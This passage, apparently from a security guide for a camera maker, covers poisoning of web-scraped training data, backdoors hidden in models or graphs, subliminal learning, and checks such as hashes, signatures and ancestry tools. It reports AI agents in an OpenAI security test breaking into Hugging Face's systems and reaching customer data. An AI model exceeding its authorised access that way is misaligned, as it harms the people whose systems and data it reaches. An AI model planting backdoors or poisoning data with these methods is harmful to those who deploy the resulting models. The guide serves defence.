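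At July 2023 prices, an estimated $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. Older lists had more expired domains, which accounted for 4.51% of FaceScrub, a face dataset from 2014, compared with 0.71% of LAION-400M. Collecting the list for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so some domains had already expired when it came out in August 2022. On that day, an attacker could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its pictures for less than $1,000.

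The researchers also bought some expired domains and recorded who requested images from them, without supplying any. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

This attacker can't change the captions, but replacing a picture captioned "empty yard" with one of a person still makes the label wrong. A reviewer who looks at the downloaded file might therefore notice the mismatch.

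Six of the lists, including LAION-400M, now come with SHA-256 hashes of the pictures, so users can check whether a downloaded file is the one the publisher recorded. The non-profit LAION computed image hashes for its larger LAION-5B dataset in March 2023 in response to the study (LAION, 2024). It withdrew that dataset in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Users must now state their affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading it.

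LAION-5B's hashes use MD5, a function for which people can construct two different files with the same hash. This weakness is of little use to someone who buys an expired domain, because they would have to match the hash of somebody else's picture. However, someone who supplied the original picture could have prepared two files with the same hash in advance.

Some datasets are still published as lists of links without hashes, including three large ones released after the first version of the poisoning study. *Theia* (2026) describes downloading Incidents1M, a picture dataset still distributed as a file of web addresses and labels. The team wanted 100,000 intact pictures, so its software replaced each dead link with another from the 1.7 million remaining. It also rejected partial downloads and error pages saved as pictures. A complete file can still be a different picture from the one the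 publisher labelled. Two teams that replace dead links this way may also train on quite different pictures under the same dataset name.

Even where hashes exist, users have to turn on verification themselves. The most common download tool, *img2dataset*, accounted for about three quarters of the requests that Carlini and colleagues logged, and its PyPI documentation lists hash verification as off by default. The tool normally computes and stores a hash of whatever it receives, which gives the maker a record of its own copy but doesn't compare that hash with the publisher's.

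The strict check also discards a lot of data. Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, has 3.3 million pictures. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the pictures that didn't match. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to pass that check. If the maker can get by with a third of the data, it should discard the mismatches. Otherwise it's probably better off with a dataset whose publisher hosts the files.

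### Taking a dataset in

The maker should download the dataset once and train only from that stored copy. It should then compute a hash for every picture and label file, and keep the list of hashes where the training team can't overwrite it. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a picture dataset, uses the hash of its contents as its address. Any change to the contents changes the address, so an update can't replace the old version unnoticed. If the maker permanently crops or resizes a picture, the NSA advises storing the result as a new entry and documenting the change.

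A matching hash shows only that the maker has the same file the publisher had. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that it doesn't show whether the data was changed before publication. For example, Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles twice a month, and Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict when the process would reach each article. An attacker could make a malicious edit just beforehand, and the published copy would keep it even if an editor removed it from the live page minutes later. The hash would still match because it is computed from the altered copy. The researchers estimated that this could affect 6.5% of English articles if Wikipedia took no other precautions.

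A stored copy also keeps faults that the publisher later removes. LAION's filters let through 2,236 links to suspected illegal material. It later found them by comparing its picture hashes with lists from child-protection organisations, so its staff didn't have to open the pictures. Anyone who downloaded the earlier version could still have the pictures. The camera maker therefore needs to record which version it has and make somebody responsible for watching for corrections. LAION's new list lets users find the removed entries in their old copies and delete them.

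The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends putting new data on an isolated system first. An image file can exploit a flaw in the program that opens it, whatever the picture shows. The maker can scan and decode the files on the isolated system, then copy to the training network only the files that pass.

The next step is removing duplicates. Hashes find exact copies, but finding resized copies requires comparing what the pictures show. NSA warns that duplicates can make a model fit the repeated examples too closely. They can also inflate test results if a copy of a training picture ends up in the test set. Large groups of near-copies are worth checking before they are deleted, since fifty almost identical pictures of a yard with the same odd object and the same label could be part of an attack. Duplicate removal won't catch a careful attacker, who will vary the background.

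### Honest mistakes and the limits of a random sample

Most wrong labels a reviewer finds will be honest mistakes. At the 7.8% error rate estimated for Visual Wake Words, a million pictures would contain 78,000 wrong labels. If an attacker had deliberately mislabelled another 100, a reviewer would struggle to tell them from the mistakes.

Honest labeling mistakes partly cancel out when they are scattered across all kinds of pictures, but not when they are systematic. If the labels usually miss people in wheelchairs, for example, the detector trains on many pictures where a wheelchair is paired with "no person". The wheelchair then acts like the sticker in the toy detector, and the result is much like an unintended backdoor.

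The maker can estimate the error rate by having people relabel a random sample of pictures without seeing the old labels. With 400 pictures and a true error rate of 7.8%, the estimate will usually be between about 5% and 10%. A sample of this size is good enough to decide whether a dataset is usable, but too small to reveal the wheelchair problem. To find that, the maker should deliberately pick pictures of rare groups and difficult scenes, such as people who are sitting, partly hidden or far away.

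A random sample is much weaker against poisoning. Suppose 100 of one million pictures are poisoned and the maker inspects 10,000. Each poisoned picture has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of drawing at least one is about

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The maker would have to inspect about 29,500 pictures to raise this to 95%. Relabelling for Wake Vision cost ten cents a picture, and at that rate the inspection would cost about $3,000.

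Drawing a poisoned picture only helps if the inspector recognises it. If the chance of recognising each one is $r$, and the maker inspects $n$ of $N$ pictures, $m$ of which are poisoned, the chance of catching at least one becomes

$$1 - \left(1 - r\,\frac{n}{N}\right)^{m}$$

| Chance of recognising a poisoned picture | 10,000 inspected | 29,500 inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 95% |
| 50% | 39% | 77% |
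| 10% | 10% | 26% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mislabelled pictures belong near the top of the table because the inspector only has to notice a person. But she would also find about 780 accidental labelling errors in the 10,000 pictures, and would have to work out that one mislabelled picture was deliberate. Clean-label pictures with a faint trigger belong near the bottom.

Checking the maker's own 50,000 pictures is more manageable. At the same price per picture, people could relabel the whole set for $5,000. If that costs too much, they could check a random sample of 10,000, which would almost always include at least one poisoned picture if the set contained 100.

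### Screening with the model's own numbers

The maker can use two statistical methods to look for poisoned pictures that people miss. Both need a model trained on the suspect data, either by the maker or by someone else. For each picture, the maker records the outputs of the layer just before the final decision, usually a few hundred numbers. The model labels a clean picture "no person" because it shows an empty yard, but it may give a poisoned picture the same label because of the sticker. The recorded numbers can therefore differ even when the labels are the same.

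The spectral signatures method takes all the pictures with one label and finds the direction in which their lists vary most. If $h_i$ is the list for picture $i$, $\mu$ is the average list and $u$ is that direction, each picture gets the score

$$s_i = \big((h_i - \mu) \cdot u\big)^2$$

The maker then inspects or removes the pictures with the highest scores.

This works when the poisoned pictures are numerous or different enough to affect the direction $u$. Let $\epsilon$ be their share of the pictures with that label, and $\Delta$ the distance between the poisoned and clean averages. The poisoning adds $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line between the two averages. If $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance that clean pictures have in any direction, the poisoning is sure to stand out only when

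$$\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,\Delta^2 > \sigma^2$$

If 5% of the pictures are poisoned, the averages have to be about 4.6 standard deviations apart. If only 100 of 500,000 are poisoned, the averages have to be about 71 standard deviations apart, which seems unlikely for a subtle trigger. The trigger might show up at a smaller distance by luck, but the maker can't count on that.

Activation clustering has the same weakness. It splits the pictures with each label into two groups according to their lists of numbers, and treats a small, tight group as suspicious. If only 100 of the 500,000 pictures are poisoned, the two groups will probably reflect an ordinary difference, such as day and night. Somebody has to look at the pictures in each group before deciding what it means.

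The maker is more likely to detect poisoned pictures if it screens smaller batches. If all 100 poisoned pictures came from one web domain that supplied 2,000 pictures with that label, they make up 5% of that batch. The maker should therefore keep the web address, uploader and date with each picture, and screen by those as well as by label. An attacker can spread the pictures over many domains to avoid this, though that costs more. An attacker who knows the screening methods can also choose poisoned pictures whose numbers stay close to those of clean ones, so passing the screening isn't strong evidence that the data is safe.

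### Labels from contractors and from other models

A labelling contractor can plant a backdoor without changing any pictures, by picking something that already appears in them, such as a yellow raincoat, and labelling everyone who wears it as "no person". Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who gather fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning on the public web.

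Poisoning a model through fine-tuning may take very few examples. Digital Trends reported in July 2026 that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, got a language model to write code with a security hole by adding ten poisoned examples. The attack took about an hour and cost under $100.

Many buyers test labellers by mixing in pictures with known answers. That finds careless workers, but a dishonest one will pass if none of the test pictures contains a raincoat. A better check is to send a random 10% of the pictures to another labeller at a different firm. If the first labeller gave 100 false labels, the chance that at least one is checked is over 99.99%. With ten false labels, it is 65%. The maker should also record who labelled each picture and review disagreements by person. If it only took a majority vote, it would correct the false labels but could miss that they all came from one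 worker.

Makers increasingly use another model to label the training pictures. The detector then learns that model's mistakes, and if the same model also labelled the test pictures, the test will count those mistakes as correct. People should therefore label at least the test set. The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly recommends giving real data more weight than generated data, because the process that generates the data can bias it.

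A hidden trait can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called "subliminal learning". According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a "teacher" language model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal, even though the numbers never mentioned them. Filtering the data for suspicious content wouldn't have prevented this, because the data didn't contain any.

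The effect depends largely on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. A short calculation suggests why. Let both start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ includes the hidden trait. For small changes, the two models' outputs on any input differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to imitate the teacher, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top} J \delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

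$$\delta \cdot \eta J^{\top} J \delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves toward the teacher's weights or stays at the same distance, whatever the input. If the student and teacher start from different base models, the same weight has a different role in each, and copying outputs no longer moves the student toward $\delta$.

That condition protects most camera makers, because a small detector can't have started from the same weights as the much larger model it learns from. The risk is greater if a maker derives two models from the same public image model and uses one to label pictures for the other. Even then, the evidence comes from language models, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect results from LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that trains small adapters instead of all the weights. Researchers can't easily test this claim on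 the OpenAI models in the original experiments, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them. A cautious maker can use a labelling model from another family.

### Evidence of poisoning outside laboratories

The Australian Cyber Security Centre states that "adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data", citing joint reporting on AI data security. It adds that research from 2025 found several affected organisations.

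The joint reporting is probably the NSA guidance that the Australian agency helped to write. That document says that malicious actors use data poisoning, but it names no incident or victim. For web datasets, it relies on Carlini and colleagues, who showed that the attack was possible and then looked for signs that somebody had carried it out. In Conceptual Captions, they found one domain that had changed hands and was serving advertisements instead of the original pictures. In LAION-400M, over four million domains had at least one changed picture, and the researchers checked a few thousand of them and found nothing malicious. Their 2022 search could easily have missed a small attack, but it does not support the claim that poisoning was already happening.

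The research from 2025 may be a survey of 3,001 security managers in the United States and Britain, 26% of whom said that data poisoning had hit their organisation (Security Boulevard, *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI*, 2025). IO (2025), which commissioned the survey, sells a platform for managing information security, so it benefits from alarming results. The figure also seems high for an attack that ordinary accuracy tests miss. Some managers may have had real evidence, while others may have counted spam or bad data. An outsider can't tell these cases apart without the altered data and an account of how the organisation found it.

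The official claim could well be true, but these sources don't establish it. The attacks are cheap enough that a maker should plan for them anyway. Keeping a fixed snapshot of the data, removing duplicates and relabelling a sample are worth doing even if the only concern is honest errors. Statistical screening and a second labelling firm are harder to justify without a real threat of poisoning, and the camera maker might reserve them for the pictures used to train its press cameras.

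## Establishing where a pretrained model came from

Even if the camera maker checks the training pictures carefully, it learns nothing about the weights it downloaded from a website. The maker has to find out whether the file is the one the developer released, whether engineers can open it safely, and which earlier models the weights descend from. These questions need separate checks, because a file can be exactly what the developer released and still run malicious code when loaded, and a harmless, properly signed file can descend from a model that nobody has named.

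### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash as an existing one. If the hash of the maker's copy matches the hash the developer published, the files are almost certainly identical. The check is weak if the maker gets the developer's hash from the same page as the download, because an intruder who controls that page can replace both.

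A digital signature ties the hash to a secret that the website doesn't need to hold. The developer creates a private key $k$, which it keeps, and a matching public key $K$, which it hands out. To sign a document $m$, it computes

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(k, H(m))$$

where $H(m)$ is the document's hash. Anyone can then run $\mathrm{Verify}(K, H(m), s)$, which returns "valid" only if somebody with $k$ signed a document with that hash.

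A model often consists of several files, so signing each one separately would be clumsy. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, that covers all of them with one signature:

1. The developer's signing program computes a hash of every file.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
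3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
4. The camera maker downloads everything and checks the signature on the manifest.
5. It computes the hashes of the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest.

The maker should also reject any file that isn't in the manifest, such as a loading script that someone has slipped into the folder. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends checking the signature right after the download and again just before loading the model. Someone could have changed the file on the maker's own server in between.

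Anyone who obtains a leaked private key can sign anything with it, so the OpenSSF format also works with Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates. The signer logs in with an existing account, Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity, and a public log records the signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, that carried out these steps automatically whenever someone uploaded a model. This is convenient for developers, but someone who takes over an account could also get valid signatures, though the log gives the real owner a chance to notice.

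The maker also has to decide in advance whose signature it will accept, because an impostor can sign a model with their own key and the signature will be valid for that key. Signing eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model only if the maker checks the signature and learned the developer's identity from somewhere other than the hub, although CoSAI claims that signing "completely" eliminates this risk. In the Kaggle design, the hub vouches for the uploader's identity, so the maker still has to trust the hub.

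Adoption of model signing looks patchy. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF says the Kaggle hub also has the signing format built in, but describes that work as an experiment. Neither helps a camera maker that gets an unsigned image model from a university's download page. The maker can ask the developers for the model's hash by another route, such as an email to an address in their paper, and keep the answer with its stored copy.

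### Why a valid signature can sit on a backdoored model

Signature verification checks hashes without running the model on any images. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned images and signs the resulting model, the signature is valid, but the detector may still report an empty yard when someone wearing the attacker's jacket is in view. A dishonest developer can also produce a valid signature for a model with a deliberate backdoor.

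CoSAI suggests that developers sign statements about more than the file's hash, such as which data and process produced the model or what score it reached on a test. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the statement can still be false. CoSAI's remedy is to trust that developer less in future, which does not fix the model if a maker already has 200,000 cameras in use.

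A December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a package many developers use to train YOLO detectors, showed that malicious software can carry a valid record of its origin. The attacker exploited a flaw in the project's automatic build process to add code that installed a cryptocurrency miner. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 reached PyPI, the main site for Python packages, with valid signed records because they had come from the project's own build process. Two more malicious versions followed within days, apparently published with a stolen access token.

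Those records helped investigators work out where the code had entered, but they couldn't protect someone who installed the package on the first day. A maker that had pinned the package to an earlier version and checked the hash would not have installed the malicious versions. This attacker wanted computing power, but malicious code in a training package could also alter the weights of models trained with it.

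A signature also stops applying once somebody changes the model. When the camera maker fine-tunes the public image model, it creates a new file that the developer never signed. The maker can sign that file itself and record the hash of the original, so that a later reader can trace the new file back to it.

The same break occurs when an intermediary quantizes a model and publishes the smaller file. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest intermediary can sign a backdoored version just as validly as a faithful one. To tell the two apart, somebody has to repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare the results.

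A pretrained model's origin can be hard to establish. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a format for quantized language models. None recorded the full build environment (the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings), so nobody could reproduce any of the files from the records alone. This is partly because GGUF has no field for that information.

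Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four repositories that did disclose their other inputs. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the 4-bit files they tested. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the missing rules for quantizing each layer, seven of eight files matched exactly on a standard PC processor. A mismatch can therefore come from an innocent difference in tools. An exact match shows only that the file was faithfully converted from the original weights, which may themselves contain a backdoor.

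The simplest solution is for the camera maker to download the full-precision model and quantize it in-house. The company then knows which tools and settings it used, and the developer's signature covers the file it downloaded.

### Files that run code when someone loads them

PyTorch, one of the main programs for training neural networks, has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's general method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, such as fetching a function by name and calling it with certain values. In an ordinary model, those functions rebuild arrays of weights. An attacker can instead name a function that runs a command on the computer, and the command will run as soon as someone loads the file.

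Criminals and researchers have both uploaded such files. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face. One gave a stranger remote control of any computer that loaded it. A year later, ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had missed. Their creators had compressed the files in an unusual way and left the pickle data damaged partway through. Python runs pickle instructions in order, so the malicious ones ran before it reached the damage. A clean scan is useful, but it isn't a good reason to open a pickle file from an unknown source.

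Weights-only formats remove this danger because they contain no instructions for the loading program to run. A file in safetensors, the most common of these formats, has a short header listing each array's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the numbers themselves. The code that reads the header could still have an ordinary bug, and a safetensors file can hold backdoored weights as easily as any other file can.

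A safe weight file can also come with unsafe code. Some models need their developer's own Python code to define the layers, and the loading program will download and run that code if the user allows it. The device maker should leave this option off and use a standard implementation of the network. If there isn't one, an engineer has to review the code as they would any other third-party software.

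Some models are available only as pickle files. PyTorch can restrict loading to plain weights and a short list of approved types, and it has done this by default since version 2.6. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, researchers found a way to run code despite the restriction, so turning it on may not fully protect an old build server. The maker can load the file once on an isolated computer without passwords or access keys, save the weights as safetensors, and then erase the computer. Only the safetensors file should reach the training network.

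### Formats that reach the device

A camera usually runs a model stored in a graph format, such as ONNX or TensorFlow Lite, or a compiled version of one. These files contain the weights and describe the network's operations and how they connect. Unlike a pickle, they normally can't call arbitrary functions, because the program on the device supports only a fixed set of operations. Some suppliers add a custom operation, which comes with its own compiled code. The maker should treat that code as third-party software, because it can do anything the camera's program can.

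An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the model's graph, as a separate branch that detects the trigger, like the second network in Gu and colleagues' thought experiment. The supplier of an ONNX file specifies the graph's layout, so a user who downloads the file may not notice an extra branch. In 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that someone can add such a branch to a finished model without changing its trained weights.

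This is one of the easier backdoors to find. The maker can build the standard version of the network and compare it with the downloaded graph, operation by operation. The maker should be able to explain every difference, especially a branch that connects the input picture to the final answer. A better option is to load only the weights into its own copy of the network, which leaves out the added branch.

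The parser, the program that reads the model file, can also have security flaws. Older versions of the ONNX library could follow a file path in a model and read files outside the model's folder. A specially built model could make older versions of TensorFlow Lite write data outside the memory set aside for it. Developers have fixed these flaws, but a chip supplier's software kit may include an old copy of either library.

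Such a flaw can do more damage on a microcontroller than on a server. Many microcontrollers run everything as one program, with little or no separation between the model's memory and the rest, so a faulty write could change the code that controls the network connection or the alarm.

The maker can keep hostile files away from the device's parser by creating the device build itself, using up-to-date tools on a separate computer and weights it has already checked. The camera should then accept only builds that carry the maker's signature. The maker can't create the build this way for a module that contains an encrypted model, like the doorbell's face recognition. The module's supplier would have to show how it tests the parser and how quickly it fixes flaws.

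### Familiar names on the wrong account

Developers usually refer to a model on a hub by an account name and a model name, and both can be misleading. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited a public language model so that it gave a false answer about the first person on the moon. It uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. The altered model scored almost the same as the original on a standard test. Checking the download against a hash from the impostor's page would not have revealed the change, because that hash would have been for the altered model.

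The name can also be correct but belong to someone new. In 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks registered account names on Hugging Face that their earlier owners had given up. Programs that still used the old names then downloaded the researchers' files, which let the researchers run their own code in test deployments on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A build script at the camera maker could have the same weakness if it downloads the latest version of a model by name.

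To avoid this, the maker can specify the exact revision as well as the name, keep its own copy, and let build scripts download only from that copy. Hugging Face identifies each revision by a hash, so if a new owner uploads a different model under the old name, a request for the old revision fails instead of returning the new model.

### Hosted models after the July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security test broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It also said it had verified that its published software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) were clean.

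A longer reconstruction followed on 27 July. According to a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets, but the break-in affected no customer-facing models. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the agents gained write access to source-code repositories, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes there. Its packages and container images also matched their expected hashes.

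The evidence for the packages seems stronger than the evidence for the models. A matching hash shows that a package hasn't changed, provided the expected hash is genuine. The company looked for tampering in the models and found none, which makes widespread tampering unlikely but is weaker evidence than comparing every model with a known good copy. noze also notes that the reconstruction is the victim's own account, which outside investigators had yet to confirm.

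The camera maker can check its own model in a few minutes. The agents' first recorded action was on 9 July. If the maker stored the model's hash before then and gets the same hash from a fresh download, the model didn't change during the break-in. If it first downloaded the model afterwards, it needs the hash or signature from the developer.

### What developers declare, and what they leave out

None of these checks shows which models the downloaded model descends from. Most users rely on the developer's description for that. Hugging Face has a field for the parent model, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the answer. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a survey by Horwitz and colleagues which found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent. Some of these have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, but an empty field doesn't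 distinguish them from models whose developers left the parent out.

Ancestry matters because models tend to resemble their parents. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) predicted the test results of up to 2,934 language models. Using family links raised the correlation between predicted and real results by as much as 7 to 10 percentage points. A maker that knows its model's parent can also tell which warnings apply to its product. Many public models descend from a few popular bases, so one newly discovered flaw could affect a great many products.

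A declaration of a model's origin can also be disputed. In July 2025, an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its language model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured the spread of the attention weights in each layer of both models and compared the results. The correlation between the two models was 0.927, while unrelated models usually scored between about 0.3 and 0.7.

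Huawei denied the claim, and the group's analysis disappeared from the site that hosted it. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party was able to repeat the analysis. A correlation of 0.927 is suspicious, but curves over a few dozen layers can resemble each other for other reasons. For example, if the spread rises steadily with depth in both models, the correlation will be high even if the models are unrelated. The comparison with unrelated models makes coincidence less likely, but it doesn't rule out similar design and training choices as the cause. A device maker choosing a model that month could not have settled the matter from either side's statement.

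### Reading ancestry from the weights

Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way from where they started, so a child model stays close to its parent. The simplest way to measure this is to write the weights of two models as long lists $a$ and $b$, in the same order, and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

If fine-tuning adds a change a tenth as long as the original list and at right angles to it, the cosine between parent and child is $1/\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 0.995. Two unrelated lists of 500,000 random numbers centred on zero typically have a cosine within a few thousandths of zero. In one example from Bin Adil and Aamir, a 4-bit copy of the language model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its full-precision parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

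Their tool, modelDNA, released in July 2026, combines this measure with three others. It compares how widely the weights spread in each layer, as in the Pangu dispute, and smaller sets of numbers, such as biases, which tend to survive heavy retraining. It also compares the largest singular values of some layers, which describe how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions.

Singular values help against a simple disguise. Somebody can reorder the units inside a network, and adjust the next layer to match, without changing any of its answers. The weights then no longer line up with the parent's, and the cosine drops. If $W$ is a layer's weights and $P$ is the reordering, the disguised layer is $PW$, and

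$$(PW)^{\top}(PW) = W^{\top}P^{\top}P\,W = W^{\top}W$$

because reordering and then undoing the order changes nothing. The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $W^{\top}W$, so they stay the same. A more determined attacker can alter those too by retraining the model enough, and Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim to detect that.

The tool samples the same positions in every model, so it can scan a language model with seven billion parameters by reading 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB. It then estimates the probability that the model descends from each candidate. It reports a match at 0.90 or above and inconclusive evidence between 0.50 and 0.90.

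Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 language models whose publishers had documented their parent models. They set two aside because they expected the tool to give no clear answer. For each of the other 13, it ranked the true parent first among eight candidates. None of the 107 comparisons between unrelated models produced a false match. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated model was 0.66.

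Still, 13 is a small sample, and a tool that misses 20% of parents would get all 13 right about one time in 18. The 107 comparisons also reused the same few models, so they provide less evidence than 107 independent ones would. Two developers with no institution behind them built the tool and chose the test models, so a buyer shouldn't treat the result as an outside evaluation, though the developers have published the data so that others can repeat the test.

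A "no match" result from the tool does not prove that a model was trained from scratch. SOLAR-10.7B, one of the two models set aside, was built by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and the tool reported no match because the number of layers differed.

The tool also can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. The new model starts from its own weights and never receives the existing model's, so comparing weights can't connect them. It also won't reveal that another model labelled the training pictures and passed on its mistakes, so the maker has to ask about that.

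Merged models pose a different difficulty, because the tool needs the right list of parents. Most merging methods add up the parents' weights in fixed proportions, which the tool can estimate from its samples. For a model with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But when Bin Adil and Aamir left the true parent of another model off the list, the calculation gave a proportion of 0.44 to one of that model's grandparents.

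### Testing a whole list of possible parents

When a model is compared with one candidate at a time, each comparison adds another chance of a false match. If each had a 1% chance of error and the errors were independent, a scan against modelDNA's 37 reference models would produce at least one false match about 31% of the time.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, test the whole list together. Their method compares answers instead of weights. It gives the same prompts to the model under examination, $g$, and to every candidate $f_i$. For each prompt $x_t$ it computes a distance

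$$L_{i,t} = 1 - s\big(f_i(x_t),\, g(x_t)\big)$$

where $s$ measures how similar the two answers are, from 0 to 1. The program picks the candidate that stands out most as closer than average. To see whether chance could explain this, it shuffles the distances among the candidates 1,000 times and counts how often the closest one looks at least as close. If that happens rarely enough, the candidate goes into the set of likely ancestors, and the program repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out.

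Qiu and colleagues prove that, given enough prompts and some statistical conditions, the set includes every true ancestor on the list with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where the user chooses $\alpha$ (0.05 gives 95%). They tested the method on 455 language models with 135 million to three billion parameters. When a list of 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average.

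The guarantee applies only if the true parent is on the list, which limits it severely. If the parent is a private model, or one the maker didn't think to include, the set can be empty without violating the guarantee. A larger list is more likely to include the parent, but it also brings in more of the parent's relatives, which can look much like it. The test models came from family links recorded on Hugging Face, so errors in those records could affect the results.

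| | Bin Adil and Aamir | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compare | Samples of the weights | Answers to the same prompts |
| Access needed | The model file | A working model and up to 100,000 prompts |
| Size of the main test | 15 language models | 455 language models |
| Promise about errors | None, only test results | At most a chosen share of missed ancestors, with enough prompts |
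| If the true parent isn't on the list | No match, or a match with a relative | The guarantee says nothing about it |
| Distillation | Invisible | Outside their definition of ancestry |

Comparing weights is probably more practical for the camera maker than comparing outputs. A person detector and a public image classifier give different kinds of answers, so comparing their outputs would take some extra work. The detector has only 900,000 weights, so comparing all of them is easy. Conversion tools often rescale the filters in each layer, so the maker should compute the cosine filter by filter, because multiplying a filter by a positive number doesn't change the cosine. But both studies used only language models, so the maker would need to try the method on image models with known parents before deciding what counts as a match.

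### When the file is genuine but its ancestry is incomplete

Suppose the public image model has a valid signature from the expected developer and comes in a weights-only format. The developer identifies the million training images but doesn't mention a parent model. The device maker can start by asking whether training began from random weights or an existing model, and whether another model supplied any labels. It should also compare the weights with those of public models of the same design.

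If the comparison clearly contradicts the developer's answer, the maker should not ship the model until the developer has explained the difference. A developer who is wrong about the parent model may also be wrong about the training data. The explanation could be innocent, such as a colleague starting from a standard set of weights and not recording it.

If the comparison finds a parent the developer forgot to mention, the maker adds it to the dependency graph and checks it like any other node.

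If the ancestry stays unknown, the maker should look for a documented model that does the job about as well. It needs to decide beforehand how much worse the replacement can be, perhaps no more than one extra missed person in every 200. Switching is easy at this stage but becomes much harder once the alarm thresholds and three device builds depend on the model.

If no documented model is good enough, the maker can still use this one in the yard cameras, provided it passes the tests for hidden behaviour. The maker should list the model's parent as "unknown" in the product's AI bill of materials (the structured list of its components). Worst-case estimates should assume that other models of unknown origin have the same parent. The maker should also keep a replacement model ready.

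The maker should not use the model in the press cameras if it can't trace the model's ancestry. Knowing the ancestry wouldn't prove that the model is free of backdoors, but if someone finds a backdoor in a popular base model next year, the maker could tell the same day whether to stop the presses. Otherwise, it would have to stop all 3,000 for every such warning, or leave them running and hope the warning doesn't apply to its model.

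## Testing a pretrained model for hidden behaviour

Suppose the camera maker has a public image model with a valid signature and a documented parent model. The weights could still contain a backdoor, and the maker doesn't know which trigger to test. It can search the model for signs of a backdoor, or alter the model to try to remove one it hasn't found. Both approaches depend on how a backdoor works inside the network.

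### Why fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

Take a single unit in a middle layer that responds only to the attacker's sticker. Let $x$ be the numbers it receives from the layer below. The unit computes

$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

and adds $c\,a$ to the score for "no person". If $g$ is the rate at which the training error changes with that score, one fine-tuning picture pushes on the unit's weights in proportion to

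$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c} = g\,a, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \begin{cases} g\,c\,x & \text{if } w \cdot x + b > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On a picture without the sticker, $w \cdot x + b$ is negative and $a$ is zero, so both pushes are zero. Clean pictures therefore don't change this unit, just as they don't change the sticker weight in the toy detector.

Real units are rarely so inactive. Fine-tuning also changes the layers below, so the sticker may no longer produce the same input to a unit. Many training programs shrink every weight slightly at each step. A backdoor may therefore weaken during fine-tuning.

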